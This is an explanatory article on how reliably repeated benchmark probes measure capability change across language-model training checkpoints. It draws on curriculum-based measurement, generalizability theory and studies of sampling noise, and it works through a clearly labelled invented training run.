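# Measuring capability change across training checkpoints with repeated probes: reliability and validity

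## Checkpoints, probes and growth slopes

Developers of language models track a model's abilities by giving it the same test, or an equivalent one, repeatedly during training. They plot the scores against the amount of training and read a rising line as growth in capability. Outside researchers do much the same with each new release. Teachers track a pupil's reading from week to week in a similar way. A test that separates good readers from poor ones may still be too coarse to show whether one reader has improved since last month, a problem education researchers have worked on since the 1970s.

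### Training runs and checkpoints

A language model is a program that predicts text using millions or billions of numbers called weights. In each training step, the model predicts every next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch of text, and the training algorithm compares these predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. A training run is the full series of steps from the starting weights to the final ones. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 7.4 billion weights, describes a run that used about 4.2 trillion tokens of general text, then another 600 billion richer in reasoning, code and long documents.

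The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) defines such a checkpoint as the complete set of a model's parameters after a given number of update steps. A checkpoint is therefore a working model, and anyone who has the file can test it long after it was saved.

Researchers rarely space checkpoints evenly, because much happens early. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly published models. Eleven fall within the first 512 steps, and from step 3,000 to step 143,000 they are 10,000 steps apart. For another open model, OLMo 3, the step count restarts in each of three stages. Checkpoint spacing and step counts matter for the growth slope, which is the change in a run's score per unit of training. The unit may be a step, a token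 or an interval between checkpoints, and scores that form a straight line in one unit can form a curve in another.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model trained on the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a planned 160-billion-token run with models trained for only 20 or 40 billion tokens in total. The checkpoints scored lower on general tasks and on mathematics. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, in the final phase of a run, and the mid-run checkpoints had not yet gone through that phase. Their scores show progress within their own run but understate how well a model could have performed if the developer had completed a run on the same amount of text.

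### Why developers test checkpoints

Every training run automatically produces one measure of progress, the loss, which is the size of the model's prediction errors. Because the loss is averaged over all the text, a model can gain or lose a particular skill without visibly changing it. Developers therefore also test particular capabilities and use the results to guide training. The ZGCM-1 team ran a fixed set of tests on its saved checkpoints, covering knowledge, question answering, mathematics, reasoning, coding and simple symbol manipulation. The results helped the team catch regressions, adjust the mixture of training text and decide when to move to the next stage. Knowledge scores mostly rose. Mathematics and coding scores also rose, but in bursts and with larger short-term swings, and the team declined to treat the curves as evidence of a steady upward trend.

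Developers also use checkpoints to choose between training recipes. They train two small models with recipes that differ in one ingredient and compare the scores, but a single checkpoint can be badly misleading. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examined whether a warm-up on artificial data helps a model learn grammar, using BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In one comparison at 500 million parameters, the model with the warm-up led by 2.93 points at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000, it trailed by 0.28 points, and it led at only two of the six. A team that saw only the last checkpoint would have adopted the warm-up even though it had no measurable benefit for grammar.

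Another reason to examine checkpoints early is to catch faults in training. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built its SmolLM3 model. The team restarted one run after a trillion tokens because of a bug in how it split the computation across processors. A second bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the data for a later phase of training. The team found this bug by chatting with intermediate checkpoints, which it recommends because test scores miss such quirks; a fixed set of tests catches only the faults that affect what it tests.

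Finally, a developer may want advance warning of a capability, especially a dangerous one such as breaking into computer systems. The closest published evidence concerns a harmless skill, copying a passage that appeared earlier in the same text. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) set thresholds in advance for this skill and for an early signal expected to precede it, then examined public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. In all three families, the signal came first. In the second OLMo generation, the signal was present after 1 billion tokens, when the skill was still absent, and the skill had passed its threshold by the 21-billion-token checkpoint. Whether a similar signal precedes a complex and dangerous skill is much harder to establish, and the copying results cannot settle it.

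Capabilities can also fade during training. The smallest Pythia model lost part of its copying mechanism late in training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of a very small model (11.5 million parameters), likewise concludes that a capability present mid-run can disappear by the end without any sign in the training curve. Testing only the final model would have missed both the gain and the later decline.

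Most people outside a laboratory never see its checkpoints. They see deployment versions, the models released to users under a name or version number. Between two versions, the developer may have restarted training from new weights, changed the model's size, or altered the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A line through successive versions then connects different models, like a line through the average heights of successive school classes, whereas a line through checkpoints follows one model, like a growth chart for one child.

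Testing conditions also tend to change. The ZGCM-1 team tested its checkpoints without any fine-tuning. For the released model, it reported results after fine-tuning, let the model write up to 258,048 tokens before and during its answer, and by default averaged 32 attempts on benchmarks without tools. A higher score for the release than for the last checkpoint would therefore reflect both improvement in the model's weights and the change in test procedure.

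### Where the word "probe" comes from

In schools, a probe is a short test that a teacher gives repeatedly to track a pupil's progress. The practice, called curriculum-based measurement (CBM), grew out of a system for special education that Stanley Deno and Phyllis Mirkin published in 1977. *The ABCs of CBM*, a handbook on the method, describes it as nearly fifty years old and still changing.

*Developing Curriculum-Based Measurement Systems For Data-Based Special Education Problem Solving* (Deno and Fuchs, 1987) describes a procedure for measuring progress in reading. At least twice a week, the teacher picks a passage at random from one level of the school's reading books, the pupil reads aloud for one minute, and the teacher graphs the number of words read correctly. A goal line runs from the pupil's starting level to the level the teacher hopes for by a set date. If several scores in a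 row fall below the line, the teacher changes the instruction. A trend line through the scores indicates how fast the pupil is improving, and Deno and Fuchs call the scatter of the scores around it "bounce".

The passages must be equally hard for the graph to show growth reliably. *Technical Adequacy of the easyCBM® Mathematics Measures* (Nese, Lai and colleagues, 2010) explains that when a score rises from one form of a test to the next, the second form may just be easier. The easyCBM system has ten forms for monitoring progress in mathematics, and its makers used a statistical model of question difficulty to match them. Developers of language models can often avoid the problem by reusing the same questions. Unlike a child, a saved checkpoint carries nothing over from one test to the next, so long as the questions and answers stay out of the training text.

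In an interview in the IRIS Center's *Progress Monitoring*, a module for teachers from Vanderbilt University, Lynn Fuchs recommends comparing a pupil's rate of growth under different kinds of teaching and keeping whichever gives the fastest growth. A developer who compares two mixtures of training text by the slopes of the scores they produce is using the same method.

Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models often use "probe" in a second sense, to mean a small classifier that they train on a model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers as it processes text. Such a classifier might predict from the activations whether a sentence is true. It detects information that the model contains but may or may not use in its answers. A probe in the school sense is a set of tasks that produces a performance score.

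### Scores, errors and reliability

A model's score on a probe is an observed score. Test theory treats it as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

A checkpoint's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions of the measurement, and the error is the difference between a single score and that average. The definition must also state what varies between repetitions. Putting the same questions to the same saved weights again averages out random variation in the answers. Drawing fresh questions each time also averages out random variation in which questions are selected, and so gives a different true score. A badly chosen probe also has true scores, but they may have little to do with the capability it is named after.

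Variance measures how widely scores spread. It is the average of the squared distances between each score and the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in points, like the scores themselves, and is roughly the typical distance from the mean. A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate, such as a score, an average or a slope, would have across repetitions of the measurement.

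Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. If error accounts for a tenth of the variance, reliability is 0.9. A probe's reliability depends on the models being compared, because the same amount of error is a larger share of the variance when the models are nearly alike. Deno and Fuchs, writing about schools, defined ordinary reliability in terms of whether pupils keep their relative scores from one testing to the next. They listed the reliability of the slope as a separate technical concern for anyone who follows pupils over time.

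Deno and Fuchs described validity as the extent to which measurements relate to their purpose or improve decisions. A probe can be reliable without being valid. For example, if its questions have leaked into the training text, scores may rise smoothly even though the skill has not improved.

### An invented run

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a developer gives a model the same 500-question probe at every checkpoint, and the checkpoints are evenly spaced through training. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so each question is worth 0.2 percentage points.

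| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores across finished models | 10 points |
| Standard deviation of one run's scores around its trend | 1.5 points, independent at each checkpoint |
| True gain of the run | 0.3 points per checkpoint interval |
| Standard deviation of true slopes across runs | 0.1 points per interval |

A true score in this example is the value of the run's trend at a checkpoint. The imagined repetitions keep the same 500 questions but redraw everything that makes a score deviate from the trend. "Independent" means that a lucky score at one checkpoint doesn't change the chance of a lucky score at the next.

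Suppose the run's true scores at four successive checkpoints are 40.0, 40.3, 40.6 and 40.9. If the measurement errors are +1.2, −0.9, +0.4 and −1.7, all ordinary for a standard deviation of 1.5, the developer sees 41.2, 39.4, 41.0 and 39.2. The model has gained 0.9 points, but its measured score has fallen by 2. Over 50 intervals the same run gains 15 points, which is easy to see despite the errors, but developers have to make decisions over shorter spans.

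Scores from real training runs scatter in this way too. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used small models to predict which of two options would perform better at a larger size. Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints improved the accuracy of those predictions by 2.4% across 30 tasks.

### Three questions to keep apart

A leaderboard is meant to show which model is better. In the invented example, two finished models often differ by 10 points or more, so an error of 1.5 points seldom reverses their order.

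*EngGPT2* (2026) used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to check whether the model had changed across several checkpoints from one stretch of training. It reported the differences between checkpoints and said that it was not concerned with leaderboard standing. In the invented run, the score changes by 0.3 points from one checkpoint to the next, a fifth of the standard deviation of the error in each score. The difference between two checkpoints includes the error from both scores.

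The rate at which a model's capability changes is a slope, and estimating it requires a series of scores. In schools, acceptable reliability takes at least six to eight weeks of data, according to *Multilevel and empirical reliability estimates of learning growth* (2022). In the example, a developer must detect differences of about 0.1 points per interval to tell a fast run from a slow one. A model's level is no substitute for a slope estimate. In *CBM maze-scores as indicators of reading level and growth for seventh-grade students*, Chung, Espin and Stevenson (2018) followed 452 Dutch pupils with weekly reading probes over 23 weeks and found no correlation between pupils' starting level and their rate of improvement.

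## Reliability across many models and reliability within one model

Across the finished models of the invented example, true scores have a variance of 100 (10 squared) and errors a variance of 2.25 (1.5 squared), so the probe's reliability is

100 / (100 + 2.25) = 0.98

A reliability of 0.98 is higher than the 0.70 to 0.90 that psychologists commonly ask for. But the true difference between two neighbouring checkpoints of one run is only 0.3 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2.1 points (1.5 times the square root of 2, because both scores contain error), which is seven times as large.

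The coefficient of 0.98 is a between-model reliability, the share of the variance in scores across a population of models that comes from true differences among them. A developer tracking one training run needs a within-model reliability, the share of the variance in one model's scores over time that comes from true change in that model. Even with the same amount of error, the two reliabilities differ because the amount of true variance differs.

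### The population behind a coefficient

Suppose the developer gives the same probe to a group of similar models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Reliability falls to 4 / (4 + 2.25), or 0.64. If the standard deviation is 1 point, reliability is 0.31.

The same is true of human tests. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) treats reliability as a property of an administration (one use of a test with one group of people), not of the test itself. For the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a widely used questionnaire, Lee cites reliability estimates from 0.41 to 0.86 across 34 samples.

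Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar effect in benchmarks where one language model grades the answers of others. On a set of questions chosen for how well they separate systems, differences among systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores across systems ranging from 2024 models to the current frontier. Among ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9%. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard, the share fell much less, from 19.2% to 15.7%, so a developer cannot assume that, as models become more similar, every test loses its ability to separate them at the same rate.

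A high reliability coefficient across models can also coexist with poor validity. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each of 25 models a questionnaire about its own behaviour 30 times. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores on a scale's questions move together across models, was at least 0.93 for all five scales. Yet the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. The alphas show that the scales separate these 25 models consistently, but not whether the scales would register a change in any one of them.

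### Splitting the variance into runs, checkpoints and questions

A single error term does not show where the error comes from. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variance in scores into several parts, and the researcher decides which parts count as true variance for a given purpose. The researcher first runs a generalizability study, estimating the size of each part from data in which people answer the same items on several occasions. In the decision study, the researcher then uses these estimates to predict the reliability of a design, such as one with twice as many items.

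In checkpoint testing, a training run replaces the person, a checkpoint replaces the occasion, and a probe question replaces the item. If several runs answer the same questions at the same checkpoints, the variance in scores has seven components.

| Component | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Run | Some runs score higher than others overall |
| Checkpoint | All runs score higher at some stages of training, usually the later ones |
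| Question | Some questions are easier for every run |
| Run × checkpoint | A run improves faster, earlier or later than the others |
| Run × question | A run does unusually well on certain questions throughout |
| Checkpoint × question | Certain questions become easier for every run at the same stage |
| Residual | Everything else, including luck on a single answer |

Hamrick, Haney and colleagues (2020), in *Using generalizability theory to evaluate the comparative reliability of developmental measures*, used coefficients that Cranford and colleagues had published in 2006. Two of them matter most here. In the version for training runs, V stands for a variance component, m for the number of questions and k for the number of checkpoints:

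between-run reliability = [V(run) + V(run × question)/m] / [V(run) + V(run × question)/m + V(residual)/(k × m)]

reliability of change = V(run × checkpoint) / [V(run × checkpoint) + V(residual)/m]

The formula for between-run reliability applies to a run's average over all k checkpoints, so it divides the residual by both k and m. The formula for change divides the residual by m alone, because testing more checkpoints improves the estimate of a run's average level but doesn't make the score at any one checkpoint more precise.

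The between-run formula also counts a run's particular strength on certain questions, the run × question component, as true variance. This makes sense if the developer cares only about these questions. If the questions represent a wider field, such as school mathematics, that component should count as error, and the coefficient will stay the same or fall.

Hamrick and colleagues applied the method to a 24-item parent-reported checklist of young children's communication skills. They had repeated reports on 172 children aged up to five years, of whom 59 had no genetic diagnosis and the others had Angelman, Prader-Willi or Williams syndrome. For the children without a diagnosis, the checklist's reliability was 0.96 when the researchers averaged all of a child's reports and 0.85 when they compared children of the same age. It dropped to 0.09 when they compared children at randomly chosen ages,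 because those scores mostly reflected how old each child was. Similarly, a comparison of models at different points in training mostly reflects how long each has trained.

The reliability of change was 0.64 for the children without a diagnosis, 0.81 for those with Prader-Willi syndrome, 0.63 for Williams syndrome and 0.53 for Angelman syndrome. These figures exclude growth shared by all the children in a group. Among the children without a diagnosis, age accounted for half of the variance, and differences in how individual children developed accounted for less than 2%. A ratio that counted the shared growth as change would be 0.98 on the same data. The published coefficient suits a researcher who wants to know which children develop unusually, but a developer who wants to know whether a run is improving at all needs to count growth that other runs share.

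The change coefficient also counts a temporary rise as true change if it appears across all the questions, as when a run does better on every question at one checkpoint and falls back at the next. This suits a psychologist studying moods or tiredness. For a growth slope, however, a rise that vanishes by the next checkpoint is noise, so a high reliability of change does not establish a lasting trend.

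### A working-memory test on smartphones

A study of human memory shows how far the two kinds of reliability can diverge. In *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity*, Hakun, Roque and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure working memory in a few minutes on a phone. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. People had to remember letters while checking sums, locations in a grid while judging whether patterns were symmetrical, or arrows while mentally rotating letters.

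In one study, 39 young adults practised in a laboratory and then carried a phone for four days. The phone prompted them four times a day to do two trials of each task, which took about three minutes in all. The researchers analysed the first 15 sessions. Each task reached a between-person reliability above 0.7 after three sessions, and a combined score reached 0.76 after two. Over the full period, the combined score reached 0.96, but its reliability of change was only 0.17 from session to session and 0.32 from day to day.

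The variance components explain the gap. Stable differences between people had a variance of 0.871, about nine times the 0.094 for changes within people across sessions. The residual variance was 1.409. Each session had three tasks, so the residual variance of a session's score was 1.409/3, or 0.470, and the reliability of change was 0.094 / (0.094 + 0.470) = 0.17. For a person's average over 15 sessions, the formula divides the same residual by 45, which leaves about 0.03. The day-to-day coefficient was higher because a day pooled 12 task scores. Hakun and colleagues estimated that doubling the testing would raise it to about 0.5.

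They then tried to make the test better at measuring change. In a seven-day study with 102 young adults and up to five sessions a day, they used only the arrow task, with three trials per session, all at the longest list length. Short lists can't measure change in someone who always recalls them perfectly. The reliability of change rose to 0.37 between sessions and 0.48 between days, but the participants, the number of trials and their difficulty had all changed at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The researchers estimated that a reliability of 0.7 would require about 12 trials per session rather than three.

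A developer who wants to rank many models needs easy questions for the weak ones and hard questions for the strong ones. During a short stretch of one training run, the model may get most of these questions right at every checkpoint or wrong at every checkpoint, so only the questions in between can show its progress.

Low reliability of change is common in diary studies but not inevitable. Rominger, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Do you feel your body right now?*, asked 141 people to rate sensations from their heart, breathing and gut an average of about 42 times each. Between-person reliability was 0.99 for both the strength and the pleasantness of the sensations, but reliability of change was 0.42 for strength and 0.60 for pleasantness. In *Examining the impact of total sleep duration on daily affect*, an experiment with 41 adolescents, morning ratings of positive mood had a between-person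 reliability of 0.98 and a reliability of change of 0.89. Reliability of change rises with the amount of true change as well as with precision, and altering people's sleep may well change their mood more than ordinary life does.

### What studies of language models have measured

Several studies from 2026 apply generalizability theory to language models, but their coefficients are not interchangeable because the studies measure different things. A difference that counts as signal in one study can count as error in another.

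Anand's object of measurement is the system, meaning a model together with a way of prompting it. The study combined 14 models with three prompt configurations to make 42 systems, and averaged over questions and over the language models that served as judges. If a judge consistently favours some systems more than other judges do, asking more questions does not remove that preference, so reliability with one judge has a ceiling. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges, and it fell to 0.40 when Anand treated the model alone as the object. The same algebra applies to checkpoints. If a single judge grades a whole run and gives higher scores to a style that the model develops halfway through, a longer probe will reproduce that error more precisely.

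In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) treats the model as the object of measurement. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (programs that organise a model's work on a task). The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Six models provide little evidence about how much models in general differ. Gringras concludes that such a score cannot support a decision about whether to release a model.

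*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) also treats the model as the object of measurement, though it uses "probe" to mean a pattern in the model's activations. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number. Increasing the number of items without limit would have raised the coefficient to 0.021, while increasing the number of prompt wrappers around the items would have raised it to 0.541. A developer who can take more measurements needs to know which source of variance is largest before deciding what to add.

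*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measures a model's profile of preferences across a set of outcomes and estimates how well a new choice of instruments would reproduce it. It reports no coefficient for a model's overall level because the analysis standardised the scores within each instrument, which forces the differences in level to zero. Similarly, a developer who rescales the scores at every checkpoint to the same average across runs erases all the growth that the runs share.

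Other studies use models to measure something else. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which examines the brands that language models recommend, measures prompts, and its reliability coefficient counts disagreement among models about the prompts as error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) measures the pairing of an item with an observation, and treats both the language model and the prompt as parts of the instrument. In both designs, a reliable score depends little on which model produced it.

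*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a low reliability coefficient can come from the responses being judged, though a reader might easily take it as a sign of a mediocre judge. In its data, a language model marks each response as passing or failing several criteria. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts without any scoring error, so a perfect judge would barely have raised it.

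None of these seven designs includes training time as a source of variation. Their methods can be used to test checkpoints, but their coefficients do not estimate how reliably a probe measures change during training.

### Reliability for a single subject

Generalizability theory finds change by comparing several people or several runs, but a developer training one large model may have only one run. Reliability can still be defined as true variance over total variance for one subject measured many times, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick began their 1968 textbook on test theory with a similar idea. According to Hunter (2026), in *Extending reliability to intensive longitudinal data with the Kalman filter*, they abandoned it at least partly because repeated measurements of one subject depend on each other, whereas different people are usually independent. For example, a person who is alert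 at noon is probably still alert at 12:05, so measurements at those two times are related.

Hunter proposes a coefficient, kappa, that accounts for this dependence. It starts from a state space model, which describes an ability that nobody observes directly and the scores that reflect it. For one ability and one score at each time, the model is

ability now = constant + A × previous ability + disturbance

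score now = ability now + error

The number A determines how much of the ability carries over. If A is 0, each moment starts afresh. If A is 0.8, then 80% of any deviation from the long-run average survives to the next moment. As long as A lies between −1 and 1, the ability varies within a stable range, and kappa is the variance of the ability divided by the variance of the scores:

kappa = S / (1 + S − A²)

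S is the variance of the disturbances divided by the variance of the errors. When S is 0.5, kappa is 0.33 if A is 0 and 0.58 if A is 0.8. Kappa is higher in the second case because disturbances to ability carry over and accumulate, so ability varies more while the error variance stays the same. An analyst who ignored the carry-over would report 0.33 in both cases and understate the reliability when A is 0.8.

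Training is meant to change a model's ability, so the ability does not stay within a stable range. For such processes, Hunter defines a kappa that has a separate value at each time point. If A is 1, so that every disturbance is permanent, and the starting ability is known, then with S still at 0.5, kappa is 0.33 after one step, 0.50 after two and 0.83 after ten. Kappa rises because the disturbances accumulate and true variance becomes a larger share of the total variance, even though the scores are no more precise.

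Hunter urges researchers to justify the time-varying form before they use it, since reliability may not be meaningful for some changing processes. For example, if the relation between the questions and the ability changes during the series, the variance may no longer reflect a single ability. Training runs raise a further problem because, in the model above, steady growth enters through the constant, which changes the average but adds nothing to the variance. A run that started at a known level and gained exactly 0.3 points at every interval would have a kappa of zero, because no part of its path is random. Kappa therefore suits the irregular part of a run's path better than its trend. Hunter also notes that the general relation between kappa and the reliability coefficients for growth curves is still unknown.

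### The same probe over 10 and 40 checkpoints

A simpler ratio that does include the trend divides the variance of the run's true scores across checkpoints by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If a run gains b points per interval over n evenly spaced checkpoints, the variance of its true scores is b² × (n² − 1)/12. With a slope of 0.3 and 10 checkpoints, this is 0.09 × 8.25, or 0.74. With an error variance of 2.25, the within-model reliability is 0.74 / (0.74 + 2.25), or 0.25. The table shows the result for other run lengths.

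| Checkpoints | Variance of true scores | Within-model reliability | Standard deviation of the error in one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 2.99 | 0.57 | 1.5 points |
| 40 | 11.99 | 0.84 | 1.5 points |

Between 10 checkpoints and 40, the coefficient rises from a value most psychologists would reject to one many would accept, even though the probe, the slope and the error are the same. It rises because the scores cover a longer stretch of training, not because there are more of them. A developer who tested only every fourth checkpoint, 10 in all, would also get 0.84.

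The coefficient also does not show whether a probe is more precise or was run over more checkpoints. Halving the error to 0.75 points over 10 checkpoints gives 0.57, the same value as 20 checkpoints with the original error. If a run has stopped improving, its within-model reliability is zero however precise the probe is, even though a very precise probe would be the best way to detect the stall.

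The reliability coefficient also depends on whether it counts growth shared across runs as change. In the invented example, the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. If the analyst counts only each run's departure from the average growth as change, and all of the scatter as error, the coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.04 with 10 checkpoints and from 0.84 to 0.37 with 40. Neither version is wrong, but readers can't interpret a reported "reliability of change" without knowing which one was used.

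Any reliability coefficient should therefore come with the standard error in score units. A developer who knows that a score has a standard error of 1.5 points can compare that error with the size of change that matters, over any stretch of training, without knowing how much scores vary across other models.

Another reason to prefer the standard error is that it can be estimated more precisely than the reliability coefficient, which also depends on the variance among systems. Anand's main result is the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect, which depends only on the error. Anand gives the reliability coefficient as an interval. The error estimate was based on tens of thousands of independent pieces of information, while the estimate of the variance among systems was based on 41, one fewer than the number of systems. The uncertainty was about 7% either way for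 the detectable difference and more than 100% for the variance among systems. A laboratory that compares three runs has only two independent pieces of information about how much runs differ.

Lee applied six defensible reliability coefficients to the same 889 sets of test data. The share of sets with reliability below 0.80 ranged from 26% to 52%, depending on the coefficient. Lee recommends that researchers say which definition of reliability they use, state the uncertainty of their estimate, and report both a strict and a lenient coefficient.

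### From differences among models to change within one

The problem extends beyond reliability. Researchers often find, by comparing many individuals, that two things go together, and then expect them to rise and fall together within each individual. The psychologist Peter Molenaar connected the objection to this step with ergodicity, a concept from physics. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* explains that the ergodic theorem describes when data about a group also apply to its members. The same process must govern every member (homogeneity), and the statistical properties of that process must not change over time (stationarity).

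A training run violates stationarity because training is meant to change the model. Suppose that finished models with high mathematics scores also have high coding scores, because larger models are better at both. Within one run, switching to training text with more code might raise the coding score while the mathematics score falls. The correlation across models would still be accurate, but it would mislead a developer who used the coding score to track mathematics during the run.

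Studies of people have found that patterns within individuals can differ from patterns across them. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports an analysis by Fisher and colleagues of six samples, in which the variance within individuals was up to four times the variance in groups. Fear and avoidance were always positively correlated across people, but the results varied much more within individuals. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. Cognitive tests are the closest human parallel to a capability probe. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* found that scores on tasks people repeated for about half a year correlated differently within a person than across people.

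When these conditions fail, a finding about the group is no longer guaranteed to apply to each member, but it may still apply to many of them. *Statistics is not measurement* therefore goes too far in holding that, because psychological phenomena are not ergodic, differences between individuals are uninformative about variation within them. The study of daily cognitive performance itself describes differences between people as the indirect, cumulative outcome of processes within them. It also discusses conditional ergodicity, the idea that researchers may be able to control for the factors that act differently at the two levels, so that what remains is homogeneous and stationary.

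Developers are better placed than psychologists to try this because they can train several small models with the same recipe and different random starting weights, and these runs are far more alike than any group of people. They can subtract the average growth curve and check whether the remaining variation behaves the same way in each run. A good place to start is the standard error. If the scatter around the trend is about 1.5 points in every run, at every stage of training, a developer can reasonably use that figure for a new run of the same kind. The developer would still need to recalculate the reliability coefficient, because scores in the new run may grow at a different rate.

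## Where the noise in a checkpoint score comes from and how it is reduced

In the invented run, scores scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A developer who wants less scatter can write more questions, collect more answers to each question, test more checkpoints or train more runs. All four cost money, and each reduces only some sources of variation.

| Source of variation | Does it cancel between two checkpoints that answer the same questions? | What averages it out? | Is it error? |
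|---|---|---|---|
| Item sampling | Largely | More questions | Yes, unless only these questions matter |
| Response sampling | No | More answers per question, or more checkpoints | Yes |
| Checkpoint noise | No | More checkpoints | Yes for the trend, no for the quality of one saved file |
| Random seed and data order | A run's lasting head start or handicap cancels within that run | More runs | Yes for judging a training recipe, no for judging this run |

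A training curve contains both response-sampling noise and checkpoint noise. Here, checkpoint noise means only the noise that would remain if the developer collected unlimited responses from every checkpoint.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates item-sampling error from response-sampling noise with an identity called the law of total variance. If a model answers a given question correctly with probability p, then

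total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p × (1 − p)

The variance of the score on a randomly chosen question has two terms. The first is large when the questions differ greatly in difficulty, and it produces item-sampling error. The second comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. If the model answers each question once, each term divided by the number of questions is its contribution to the variance of the average score.

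At an average accuracy of 40%, the response-sampling and item-sampling terms add up to 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Response sampling would account for the whole total if the model had a 40% chance on every question, and item sampling would if the model always solved two fifths of the questions and never solved the rest. Wang finds that the success rates of real models roughly follow a particular beta distribution, which splits the total equally between the two terms. With the invented probe's 500 questions, each term gives a standard error of √(0.12/500), or about 1.5 percentage points. Response sampling alone could therefore produce all the scatter in the invented run.

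Item-sampling error adds almost nothing to that scatter. A set of questions that happens to be easy raises every score in the run by a similar amount, so most of the error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from another. The difference can still contain some error, because the run may by chance have improved more on these 500 questions than on others like them.

Repeating the test cannot reveal the error that comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, one model solves 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and another solves 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Every repetition shows the same two-point lead, but a fresh set of 100 questions would shift each model's score by about 5 points. Likewise, a training curve on fixed questions can be smooth even when part of its slope comes from the choice of questions. Reducing this error requires more questions or better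 chosen ones.

How much item-sampling error remains in the difference between two models' scores depends on how similar the models are. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model repairs real software. For the difference between the runs, the standard error from item sampling was about a sixth of that from response sampling. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

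This gain is almost exactly what one would expect from the one-to-six ratio. In units of the item-sampling variance, the total variance falls from 1 + 36 = 37 to 1 + 36/5 = 8.2, so the standard error shrinks by a factor of 2.1 and a difference of 1.7 standard errors becomes one of 3.6. No amount of averaging could shrink the original standard error by more than a factor of about six, because the item-sampling part would remain. In comparisons between different finished models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, that part was relatively larger, though typically still less than half the response-sampling part.

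Developers sometimes try to remove response-sampling noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that response sampling was the larger source of noise at a temperature of 0.8 and item sampling was the larger source at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. A low temperature makes a checkpoint's answers repeatable, but it does not make the score a more precise estimate of the checkpoint's skill on questions of this kind. It can also change the average score. Fixing the random seed does not change the average, but it guarantees repeatable answers only if the weights are identical, and the next checkpoint has different weights.

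Measuring the variance within each question and then averaging over questions gives a more precise estimate of response-sampling noise than running the whole probe several times and taking the standard deviation of the results. The whole-probe method wastes information. Wang compared the two methods in a simulation of 100 questions with five answers each. Both estimate the same quantity, but the estimates from the whole-probe method had 500 times the variance. A developer who has saved the individual answers can use the more precise method without running the probe again.

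### Scores that swing from checkpoint to checkpoint

Even with unlimited answers from each checkpoint, a score would fluctuate during training because the weights keep changing. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They tested checkpoints on nine categories of task, and in every category except machine translation, the largest model's scores fluctuated over short stretches both early and late in training. The answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong, and the larger models were not consistently more stable than the smaller ones.

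Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 0.5 points on mathematics and 0.6 points on all categories combined. Response-sampling noise and real growth may each account for part of this variation. *Signal and Noise* reports a similar figure for ARC Challenge, a test of school science, on which scores covered a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters.

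Such a swing is error when estimating a growth slope, but it matters when a developer chooses which saved file to release, because users will get that file's particular strengths and weaknesses. The highest score in a series is still suspect. Among 30 independent scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points around a flat trend, the best will on average be 3 points above the trend. Any part of that lead that comes from checkpoint noise is a real advantage on these questions, but any part that comes from response sampling will disappear when the developer tests the file again.

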